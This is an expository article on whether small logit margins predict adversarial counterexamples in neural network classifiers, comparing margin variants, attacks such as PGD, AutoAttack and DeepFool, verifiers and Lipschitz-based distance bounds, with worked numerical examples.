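# The gap between the top two logits as a guide to adversarial counterexamples in neural network classifiers

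## Logits, adversarial counterexamples and the small-gap heuristic

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed number of classes. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the largest logit. The logit margin of an input is the largest logit minus the second-largest. In robustness testing, a common heuristic is that a small logit margin is a sign of weakness, because when the top two scores are close, a small change to the input should be enough to swap their order. Testers use the margin to decide which inputs to attack first, which wrong class to aim for, and which part of a verification problem to work on next.

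### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier with K classes is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns K logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The class with the second-largest logit is the runner-up class. Most classifiers pass the logits through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the predicted class.

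Suppose a three-class network classifies two inputs. The first has logits 4.1, 3.9 and 0.2. The margin between the top two is 0.2, and softmax gives those classes probabilities of about 54 and 45 per cent, so the classification is a close call. The second has logits 9.0, 2.0 and 1.0, a margin of 7.0 and a top probability of 99.9 per cent, so it looks clear-cut. Someone following the heuristic would focus the search for counterexamples on the first input.

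The predicted class can change only where the two largest logits tie. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) defines the decision boundary by this tie, so the logit margin is zero everywhere on it. With many classes, the boundary is the union of the surfaces between the regions of each pair of classes, as *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes it. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Testers would like to know this distance. Computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), whereas the logit margin comes with every prediction.

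A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest amount by which any single number in the input changes. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A robustness question specifies a norm and a perturbation limit ε, and concerns every input within ε of the original input x. These inputs form a region called the ε-ball, although under the ℓ∞ norm it is a cube. A counterexample, or adversarial example, is a point in the ball that the network assigns to a different class from x. The network is locally robust at x if the ball contains no counterexample; otherwise x is fragile.

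Local robustness is a property of one input at one perturbation limit. A network can be robust at an input it misclassifies, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples only for inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is likewise the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both without perturbation and under a stated attack and limit.

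### The usual test problems

Much of the evidence on margins comes from four test problems. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes, with 784 grey-scale pixels per image. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes respectively. Each CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and each CIFAR test set has 10,000 images.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limits are 0.3 in ℓ∞ for MNIST, 8/255 in ℓ∞ for both CIFAR sets, and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 limits allow quite different changes, so an image can be robust under one and fragile under the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

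ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype made of 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers that describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative values with zero. The *lowest* score marks the best advisory, so the margin is the second-lowest score minus the lowest. A program that applies the usual formula to the raw scores will measure the gap between the two worst advisories.

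### Attacks, verifiers and adversarial training

An attack searches the ball for a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. If the attack finds none, the input may be robust or the search may have been poor.

The best-known attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used as their standard adversary in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD computes how changing each number in the input would affect the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and takes a step that increases the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back to the nearest place inside. It then repeats the process.

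PGD can fail badly when its step size or loss function is poorly suited to the network. To address this, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and one searches at random without gradients. AutoAttack broke many inputs that had survived earlier attacks. Across 49 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

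A verifier tries to prove whether a network is locally robust. Most verifiers search for a counterexample, so "SAT" (satisfiable) means that one exists and "UNSAT" means that the network is locally robust. A complete verifier always reaches one of these answers, given enough time. PyRAT, one of the tools in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, is complete for ReLU networks. SobolBox, another entrant, also prints "unsat", but it relies on sampling and local optimisation, which don't prove that no counterexample exists.

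Verification tools often use attacks and proofs in sequence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the following year's contest, describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD first. If PGD finds no counterexample, SuperSimple uses bound propagation to compute guaranteed ranges for the network's outputs over the whole ball. It is an incomplete verifier because it returns "unknown" when those ranges are too loose to rule out a change of class.

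Adversarial training uses an attack to make a network harder to fool. For each training input, the attack searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, and training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss at that perturbed point. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a min-max problem, where the aim is to find weights that minimise the maximum loss over the ball of allowed perturbations.

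Adversarial training helps, but it leaves many inputs fragile. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation limit of 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered test images and 75.28 per cent under attack. About 1,800 of the 10,000 test images are therefore classified correctly only when they are not attacked. The 98 models in that category average 87.49 per cent on unaltered images and 53.44 per cent under attack, and the 38 CIFAR-100 models average 66.61 and 32.12 per cent.

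Ranking inputs is useful when, as here, some are fragile and others are robust. If a network has had no adversarial training and an attack breaks every input, no score can separate the fragile inputs from the robust ones. Ngnawé and colleagues make the same point about input margins, which they regard as informative mainly for robustly trained models, where only some inputs are vulnerable.

### Thousands of inputs and a limited budget

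Checking one input properly takes a lot of computation. At its standard settings, AutoAttack can run 1,900 gradient iterations on an image that resists it, then query the network another 5,000 times. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports robustness on a random quarter of the CIFAR test images because each adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the network.

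Proofs take longer, and their running time is hard to predict. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They checked local robustness at five inputs of one ACAS Xu network, with five limits on perturbation size for each input. The checks took between one second and 14,560 seconds (about four hours). Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017, but Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem. Their 2026 competition allowed up to six hours for 186 ACAS Xu instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a timeout. It allowed up to 5.6 hours for 200 CIFAR-100 instances, or about 100 seconds each. At that rate, the full CIFAR-100 test set could occupy a machine for more than eleven days.

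Computing the logit margin takes one forward pass through the network per input. A tester can compute it for all 10,000 images, sort the images by margin, and start with the smallest margins. It takes experiments to find out whether this order works better than a random one, and the answer depends on what the tester wants the order to achieve.

### One heuristic, three claims

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) stated explicitly in *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* that an input whose two largest outputs are close "is likely to have counter-examples around". They knew of no earlier method for selecting inputs on this basis, and they tested the heuristic on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with a verifier and four attacks.

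The argument for the small-gap heuristic is that a ReLU network is a continuous function, so a sufficiently small change to the input produces only a small change in the logits. Such a change may reverse the order of two nearly equal logits, but should not reverse the order of two that are far apart. The argument's weakness is that continuity does not determine how far the logits move for a given change in the input, and that rate can differ from one input to another.

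The heuristic, as people now use it, bundles together three claims:

- The fragility claim: inputs with small logit margins are more often fragile than inputs with large ones.
- The search-time claim: an attack or verifier finds counterexamples sooner near inputs with small margins.
- The runner-up claim: the runner-up class is the one to aim for.

Feng and colleagues explicitly state the fragility and search-time claims. They imply the runner-up claim when they describe the top two scores trading places. It is also a different kind of claim, because it compares classes at a single input, while the other two compare different inputs.

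Each claim can fail while another holds. In the earlier examples, the close call has logits (4.1, 3.9, 0.2) and the clear-cut input has logits (9.0, 2.0, 1.0). Let ε be 0.1. If the close call's gap of 0.2 shrinks by at most 1 per unit of change in the input, a tie between its top two classes requires a change of at least 0.2. The close call is then robust, provided that no change of size up to ε lets the third class catch up. If the clear-cut input's gap of 7.0 can shrink by 100 per unit, a change of 0.07 closes it, so that input is fragile despite having the larger gap.

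One such pair does not refute the fragility claim, which is about frequencies, so testing it requires a count over many inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues made a similar comparison on adversarially trained CIFAR models and found strong agreement between logit margin and input margin for most but not all of the models.

Now suppose that the third class at the close call trails the top class by 3.9, as before, but that this gap can shrink by 50 per unit. A change of 0.078 is enough to close it, while the runner-up still needs 0.2. The close call is fragile, as the fragility claim predicts, but an attack aimed only at the runner-up will find nothing within the limit. AutoAttack guards against this case by running targeted attacks on the nine highest-scoring rival classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all of the rivals.

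The search-time claim can fail even where small-margin inputs are fragile more often. Counterexamples may occupy a small pocket of the ball that gradient steps tend to miss, so the attack uses its whole allowance. A verifier may be slow on inputs that are only narrowly robust. For one of the five ACAS Xu inputs tested by Katz and colleagues, their verifier found a counterexample in 24 seconds at a limit of 0.05. At 0.025 there was none, and the proof took 609 seconds, compared with 57 seconds at 0.01. The slower proof was the one whose limit was closer to the input's actual distance from the boundary. This is a single input tested with an early tool, but if many small-margin inputs behave the same way, a queue sorted by margin will put some of the slowest proofs near the front.

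When nearly every input to a network is fragile, the margin cannot distinguish fragile inputs from robust ones, but it may still indicate which inputs will yield a counterexample soonest.

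## Computing the margin and choosing which version to rank by

Papers and software use "margin" to mean several quantities, which can rank the same inputs differently. The versions differ in which class they start from, whether they use logits or probabilities, and what, if anything, they divide the gap by.

### Predicted class or true class

The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is never negative. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, use the true class's logit in place of the predicted class's. Their version is positive only when the network classifies the input correctly, and in that case the two versions are equal.

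Suppose a classifier gives an image logits of 5.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 1.0 for frog. The predicted-class margin is 2.0 whatever the image shows. The true-class margin is 2.0 if the image shows a cat, −2.0 if it shows a dog and −4.0 if it shows a frog.

Sorting by true-class margin in ascending order puts every misclassified input ahead of every correctly classified one, starting with those whose margins are most negative. The CIFAR-100 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested classify between 54 and 74 per cent of the test images correctly, so roughly 2,600 to 4,600 of the 10,000 images would come before the first correctly classified one. Sorting by predicted-class margin mixes the errors in with the correctly classified inputs.

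For robust accuracy, it is simplest to remove misclassified inputs before sorting. They already count as failures, so attacking them wastes time, and the two versions of the margin are the same for the remaining inputs. For local robustness, misclassified inputs stay in the ranking, and the predicted-class version is the right one because the true-class version would rank even a very stable misclassified input among the most fragile. The predicted-class version is also the only one available when inputs have no labels. It can't show which predictions are wrong, because a fragile input may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

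The true-class version suits training, where labels are available and misclassified examples should get more attention. One version of the margin in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) is the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable other class. The method gives more weight to examples with smaller margins, so misclassified examples, whose margins are negative, get the most.

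### Logits or probabilities

Softmax gives class k the probability p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j). Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest probabilities, and f₁ and f₂ the corresponding logits. Dividing p₁ by p₂ cancels the sum:

p₁ / p₂ = exp(f₁ − f₂), so f₁ − f₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂).

A tester who sees only probabilities can therefore recover the logit margin, unless p₂ has been rounded to zero. The formula also shows that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the margin unchanged, although it changes the largest logit. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of systems that rank candidate diagnoses for rare diseases, favours the margin over the top score because a shift common to all candidates can reorder cases by top score but cancels in the margin.

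The difference between the top two probabilities, p₁ − p₂, is a different score from the logit gap. Suppose a nine-class network receives two inputs. Input A has probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 on three classes and almost zero on the other six. Input B has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.12 on its top two classes, with the remaining 0.58 spread evenly over the other seven. The table compares the two margins with three common measures of uncertainty: the maximum probability p₁, the entropy −Σ p_k ln p_k, and the Gini score 1 − Σ p_k², which is the probability that two random draws from the predicted distribution give different classes.

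| Score | Input A | Input B | Ranked as the closer call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin, ln(p₁/p₂) | 0.51 | 0.92 | A |
| Probability gap, p₁ − p₂ | 0.20 | 0.18 | B |
| Maximum probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | B |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 2.06 | B |
| Gini score | 0.62 | 0.85 | B |

The two measures disagree because the probability gap also depends on the other logits. It equals p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ + p₂) · tanh((f₁ − f₂)/2), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the logit margin grows. The top two classes hold 0.80 of the probability at A but only 0.42 at B, which shrinks B's probability gap.

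Neither order is correct in general. To swap the top two classes, an attack has to close a logit gap of 0.51 at A and 0.92 at B, which favours attacking A first. But B's seven other classes are only 1.29 below the top class, so B has eight classes within that distance and A has two. Since a class other than the runner-up may overtake the top class first, B may still be the easier target.

With only two classes, p₁ + p₂ equals 1 and each of these scores depends on the logit margin alone. They therefore all produce the same ranking, as *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) notes for maximum probability and entropy on Waterbirds, a two-class set of bird photographs. In the usual 32-bit format, however, probability gaps round to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 18, so the most confident inputs all tie unless they are ranked by the logit margin itself.

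### What changes when the logits are rescaled

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant changes neither the predictions nor the decision boundary. It multiplies every margin by that constant, so the margins keep their order. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that temperature scaling therefore does not change the ranking by logit margin. This common adjustment divides all logits by a constant to make the probabilities more realistic.

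The values themselves do change, which makes a threshold from one network useless for another. For each network, Ngnawé and colleagues found the logit margin that 95 per cent of the fragile test images fall below, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10 this threshold ranged from 1.20 to 11.04, and both extremes came from ResNet-18 networks. A margin of 3 is therefore well above the lower threshold but far below the higher one. Scale may not explain the whole difference, since the network with the higher threshold is also less robust (37 per cent robust accuracy against 51). A tester has to set any cut-off separately for each network, using inputs already tested with an attack.

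Rankings by probability-based scores can change with scale. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, write the maximum probability as

p₁ = 1 / Σ_j exp(−λ(f₁ − f_j)),

where λ is the constant that multiplies the logits. Every class contributes to the sum through its gap to the leader. As λ grows, the larger gaps matter less and less, until the runner-up's gap determines the order. They prove that rankings by maximum probability, entropy and a score equivalent to Gini all approach the logit-margin ranking in this limit.

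Inputs A and B show the effect with a modest λ of 3. Their maximum probabilities become 0.78 and 0.83, and their probability gaps become 0.61 and 0.77. Both scores now rank A as the closer decision, although the network's decisions have not changed. The logit margins become 1.53 and 2.75, so their order stays the same.

This invariance requires the same constant for every input. Cattelan and Silva also tried centring each input's logits and dividing them by their norm. That norm varies from input to input, so the order of the margins can change.

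### Distance in the last feature space

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. The earlier layers turn the input x into a list of features z = h(x), and the last layer computes a logit f_k = w_k · z + b_k for each class k, where w_k is a weight vector and b_k is a constant. We can therefore convert a logit gap into an exact distance in feature space.

Let i be the predicted class and j a rival. They tie where (w_i − w_j) · z + b_i − b_j = 0, which defines a flat surface (a hyperplane). Moving the features by η changes the gap between the two logits by (w_i − w_j) · η. In the ℓ2 norm, the fastest way to close the gap is to move directly against w_i − w_j, which reduces it by ‖w_i − w_j‖₂ per unit of movement. The distance to the tie is therefore

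d_ij = (f_i − f_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖₂.

For distances in another norm, the denominator is the dual norm of w_i − w_j. For example, an ℓ∞ distance uses the ℓ1 norm. The feature margin is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes.

If every pair of weight vectors is the same distance C apart, the feature margin is the logit margin divided by C, and both give the same ranking. This always holds with two classes. With more classes, unequal distances can change the ranking of the inputs and which class is nearest. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 1.0 below the top logit and its weight vector is 2 away from the top class's, while a third class's logit is 1.2 below and its weight vector is 4 away. The distances to their decision boundaries with the top class are 0.5 and 0.3, so the third class is closer than the runner-up.

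Ngnawé and colleagues compared the two margins on 26 adversarially trained networks, half for CIFAR-10 and half for CIFAR-100. They measured how well each ranking agreed with input margins estimated by an attack, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and is near 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, ranking by the feature margin instead of the raw margin raised τ by at most 0.04 and never lowered it. On CIFAR-100, the difference was at most 0.01 in either direction. They conclude that the correction has a negligible effect and that using the raw margin avoids the search over rival classes.

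For CIFAR-10 that conclusion is a little too strong. On one network, with a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the fragile images, the feature margin reduced the share of robust images wrongly flagged from 30.9 to 25.7 per cent. It also takes little computation, because the weight distances depend only on the network. A tester can compute all 45 of them once and then needs nine divisions per image. With a hundred classes there are 4,950 distances, and the CIFAR-100 results give little reason to compute them.

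The "geometric margin" of Liang and colleagues can be confused with the distance to a tie between two classes. It divides each logit by the norm of its own weight vector, then subtracts the second-largest result from the largest. Each scaled logit is the distance to the surface where that logit is zero, and a multi-class network doesn't change its prediction there. The score therefore doesn't measure the distance to a tie, and the class with the largest scaled logit can differ from the predicted class.

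Distance in feature space also does not account for the earlier layers, which may stretch some changes to the input and shrink others. The gradient-normalised margin accounts for them by dividing the logit gap by the norm of its gradient with respect to the input.

### Uncertainty scores from software testing

Most comparisons of these scores come from work on finding mistakes. Labelling test data by hand is expensive, so software testers want to start with the inputs that a network has probably misclassified. In *DeepGini*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) proposed sorting inputs by the Gini score. On MNIST, this sorting found misclassified images much sooner than methods based on which neurons an input activates. They regarded entropy as almost equivalent and preferred the Gini score because it is simpler, but they didn't test the two against each other.

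Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, ran that comparison on three image problems and IMDb, a set of film reviews that a network labels as positive or negative. They trained 100 models per problem and measured how early each ordering reached the misclassified inputs, on a scale where a random order scores about 50 per cent. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, entropy scored 70.97, the Gini score 70.89, maximum probability 70.81 and the probability gap 70.55. The largest spread was on artificially corrupted MNIST images, where the probability gap did best (88.61) and entropy worst (87.27). On IMDb, which has two classes, all four scored the same. They found no statistically significant differences among the scores based on softmax probabilities, which did not include the logit margin.

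Cattelan and Silva did include it, in a study of 84 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their task was selective classification, in which a system declines to answer when a score suggests it may be wrong. The table gives their error measure for two of the networks, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
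|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Probability gap | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| Maximum probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Gini score | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |

They chose EfficientNet-V2-XL because its maximum probability was unusually poor at revealing mistakes, so its results are extreme. They suggest that such networks give too much probability to unlikely classes, perhaps because of their training, and that the logit margin ignores those classes. Rescaling the logits to suit the task reduced the error for maximum probability to 0.196, almost the same as for the logit margin. On VGG16, the logit margin was slightly worse than every other score except the largest logit.

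*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) explains when each score should work. If the top probability equals the true chance that the prediction is correct, the odds of a correct answer are p₁/(1 − p₁), and ranking by maximum probability is optimal for catching mistakes. If the classes below the runner-up also have negligible probability, 1 − p₁ is close to p₂, so the odds are close to p₁/p₂. That ratio is the exponential of the logit margin, so ranking by the margin is also optimal. Inputs A and B both violate the second condition.

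All of these results concern misclassification, so they do not settle which score best predicts adversarial fragility. The experiments in *DeepGini* that included adversarial images don't settle it either. Feng, Wan and colleagues mixed finished adversarial images into the test set and measured how early these appeared in the Gini ranking, whereas a tester planning an attack needs to find unaltered images that the attack could break. Weiss and Tonella left adversarial images out of their study because an attack that makes the smallest sufficient change tends to leave the top classes nearly tied, which makes its output easy to spot. Finished adversarial images can differ greatly in margin from unaltered ones. For the CIFAR-10 network with the threshold of 11.04, 99 per cent of the adversarial images that Ngnawé and colleagues generated had a logit margin of 0.06 or less.

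Liang and colleagues compared scores by distance to the decision boundary in a toy problem with two input dimensions and four classes. When they rejected the 20% of points with the lowest scores, ranking by margin left no points on the boundary, while ranking by the other scores left some. The classifier in that example is linear and symmetric, and its logit margin is exactly √2 times the distance to the boundary, so rejecting by margin was guaranteed to remove the points closest to the boundary. In deep networks, the ratio of margin to distance is not fixed.

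## What a margin implies about distance to the decision boundary

An input's distance from the decision boundary depends on both the size of its logit gap and how fast that gap closes as the input changes. How much a tester can infer about fragility from the gap therefore depends on what they know about this rate.

### What continuity proves

Feng and colleagues justify the small-gap heuristic in four steps:

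1. The ReLU function is continuous.
2. Multiples, sums and compositions of continuous functions are continuous.
3. A ReLU network combines only such operations, so each of its logits is a continuous function of the input.
4. An input with a small logit margin therefore tends to be a weak point, because a small change to it may change the predicted class.

They prove the first two steps, and the third follows from them, but the fourth does not. A function f is continuous at x if, for every tolerance t > 0, there is a radius r > 0 such that every input within r of x has an output within t of f(x). So a small enough change to the input changes the output only slightly. A counterexample needs a small change that reverses the order of two logits, and continuity does not guarantee that one exists.

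Continuity implies that every input without an exact tie for the top logit is robust at some perturbation limit, however small its margin, but it doesn't determine the size of that limit. If an input has a logit margin of m, we can choose a tolerance of m/2 in the definition of continuity. Within the corresponding radius, each logit changes by less than m/2, so no other logit can reach that of the top class.

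An input with a smaller margin can be farther from the decision boundary if the logits are flat around it. Consider a continuous network with one input number x and two logits, f₁ = 0.01 and f₂ = ReLU(x − 5). At x = 0 the logits are 0.01 and 0, so the margin is 0.01. But f₂ stays at 0 until x reaches 5, and the logits don't tie until x = 5.01. At x = 5.5 the network predicts the second class with a margin of 0.49, and the tie is 0.49 away. The input x = 0 is therefore about ten times as far from the boundary as x = 5.5, despite its smaller margin.

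The mistake may come from an informal description of continuity that Feng and colleagues give just before the formal definition. They describe it as the property that some change in the input can produce any small change in the output. The heuristic needs something like this property, but the formal definition doesn't imply it, and it doesn't hold in the flat region described above. Even this property would not be enough, because the required change in the input might be large.

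Step 4 is a claim about frequencies. Trained networks may have few flat regions, or similar slopes around most inputs, but whether they do is an empirical question that continuity does not help answer.

### A guarantee in one direction

The proof that ReLU is continuous contains a stronger fact. In each of the four cases that Feng and colleagues consider, the output changes by no more than the input does. A linear layer also has a maximum factor by which it can stretch a change. A ReLU network therefore has a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

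‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂ for every input x and every change δ.

This is enough to turn a logit margin into a guaranteed distance. Let v be the change in the list of logits when the input changes by δ. The gap between the predicted class i and a rival j changes by v_i − v_j. For a given length of v, this difference is largest when v_i and v_j are equal and opposite and every other entry is zero, in which case its size is √2 · ‖v‖₂. Since ‖v‖₂ is at most L · ‖δ‖₂, the gap can shrink by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. A tie requires it to shrink by at least the logit margin m, so

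input margin ≥ m / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 is specific to the ℓ2 norm. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show that when a network's inputs and outputs are both measured in the ℓp norm, the divisor is 2^(1/q) · L, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞, this is 2L. In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, Khazem (2026) measures the input change in ℓ2 but the logit change by its largest entry, and also gets a divisor of 2L. The value of L also depends on the norms used. A tester who measures L as Khazem does but divides by √2 · L instead of 2L will overstate the guaranteed distance by 41 per cent.

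Suppose L is 2 and the perturbation limit is 0.5 in ℓ2. Any input with a margin above √2 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.41 is certainly robust, so every fragile input has a margin of 1.41 or less. But an input with a margin that small is not necessarily fragile. For example, an input with a margin of 0.1 is guaranteed to be at least 0.035 from the decision boundary, but its actual distance could be 0.035 or 50.

The bound also allows an input with a larger margin to be closer to the decision boundary. With L = 2, inputs with margins of 1 and 2 are guaranteed to be at least 0.35 and 0.71 from the boundary. If the first input lies in a flat region, it may be 10 away, while the second may be only 0.71 away.

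To prove that a small margin means a nearby boundary, a tester would need a minimum slope as well as a maximum. Suppose the gap to the runner-up is a smooth function whose gradient has a norm of at least c at every point until the tie. Following the steepest downward path then closes the gap within a distance of m/c. The input margin therefore lies between m/C and m/c, where C = √2 · L. Ranking two inputs by margin is guaranteed to match ranking them by distance only if the larger margin is more than C/c times the smaller. In a network with flat regions, c is zero, so no difference in margin can guarantee that the rankings match.

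### Why the constant is usually too large

The usual way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the constant of a composition never exceeds this product. The true constant can be far smaller. Suppose one linear layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A logit margin of 1 would then guarantee a distance of 0.007 using the product and 0.71 using the true constant.

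The calculation may be impossible for transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input.

Without a usable Lipschitz constant, the size of the margin does not indicate how far away the decision boundary is. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1, on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146. The other network has a margin of 0.34, which certifies a distance of about 0.24. Its margin is thirty times smaller, but its boundary is more than three times as far away. A tester ranks inputs within one network, but the same mismatch occurs there if the slope varies enough across the input space.

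### Bounding the slope near one input

A bound on the slope near x can be much tighter than one for the whole input space. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived such a bound for each rival class separately. Write g_j = f_i − f_j for the gap between the predicted class i and a rival j. As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the total change in g_j is the accumulated slope along the line. The slope at any point y is at most the norm of the gradient ∇g_j(y), so the gap can't close until

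‖δ‖_p ≥ g_j(x) / (largest value of ‖∇g_j(y)‖_q on the path).

As before, 1/p + 1/q = 1. Because the path is unknown, Hein and Andriushchenko take the largest gradient norm anywhere within a radius R of x and call it the local cross-Lipschitz constant. The resulting distance is valid only up to R, because the gradient may be larger outside the ball. They then take the smallest distance over all rival classes and choose the R that makes it largest.

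Suppose there is one rival class and the gap is 1. Within R = 0.1, the steepest slope of the gap is 4. Dividing the gap by this slope gives 0.25, but the guarantee is only 0.1 because the slope bound holds only within R. Within R = 0.2, the steepest slope is 5 and the guarantee is 0.2. Within R = 0.4, the steepest slope is 20 and the guarantee falls to 0.05. Of these three radii, 0.2 gives the largest guarantee.

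Hein and Andriushchenko also explain why global constants do badly on robust networks. An ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions and change sharply between them. Its global constant would reflect only the sharp transitions, even for inputs far from them. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Their method for neural networks handles networks with a single hidden layer, and they note that computation grows rapidly with more layers. Their theorem also requires a differentiable classifier, which excludes ReLU networks, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the guarantee to them.

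*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents a newer way to compute certified local constants and converts them into distances with the √2 formula. It compares an ordinary MNIST network with a robustly trained one at eight ℓ2 radii between 1/256 and 1/2. At every radius, the robustly trained network had smaller local constants at 20 sampled images and failed less often under a PGD attack.

Estimating the slope from random samples takes less computation but gives no guarantee, because the samples can miss a direction that an attacker will look for. Khazem measures the average change in the logits under random noise and points out that stability on sampled perturbations doesn't imply a small worst-case constant.

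### The gradient-normalised margin

For ranking inputs, a tester may prefer a good estimate of distance to a weak guarantee. The simplest one treats the network as linear around x. For a small change δ,

g_j(x + δ) ≈ g_j(x) + ∇g_j(x) · δ.

The shortest ℓ2 change that brings the right-hand side to zero points opposite to the gradient. Its length, g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖₂, is the gradient-normalised margin for rival j. For ℓ∞ changes, the divisor is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, as it was for distances in feature space. The smallest value over all rivals estimates the input margin.

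Take two inputs with one serious rival each:

| Input | Logit margin | Slope of the gap | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Sorting by logit margin puts A first, although its estimated distance is four times as large.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack from this calculation. The attack computes the ratio for every rival class, moves the input to the nearest estimated tie, and recalculates the gradients there. It repeats this until the predicted class changes, then lengthens the total change by 2 per cent to move the input past the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, the changes it found averaged 2.3 per cent of the image's ℓ2 norm. A one-step gradient attack, set strong enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images, needed 12 per cent.

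Hein and Andriushchenko divide the margin by the largest gradient norm in a ball around x, whereas DeepFool's first step divides it by the gradient norm at x alone, giving the gradient-normalised margin. The largest norm in the ball is at least as big as the norm at x, so their guaranteed distance never exceeds the gradient-normalised margin. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, and both values equal the true distance. For a ReLU network, the gradient-normalised margin is exact if no unit switches on or off within that distance of x.

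Beyond that range, the estimate can be too large or too small. Let f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5x + 100 · ReLU(x − 0.1). At x = 0 the gap is 1 and the slope of f₂ is 0.5, so the estimated distance is 2. But f₂ becomes much steeper at x = 0.1, and the two logits tie at about x = 0.11. If f₂ is instead 8x − 8 · ReLU(x − 0.1), the estimate at x = 0 is 0.125, but f₂ levels off at 0.8 and never reaches f₁. In the flat region described earlier, the gradient at x = 0 is zero, so the estimate is infinite, although there is a boundary at 5.01.

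The gradient-normalised margin is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the input margin. The size of a change that DeepFool finds is an upper bound, because the network assigns a different class to the altered input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest such change.

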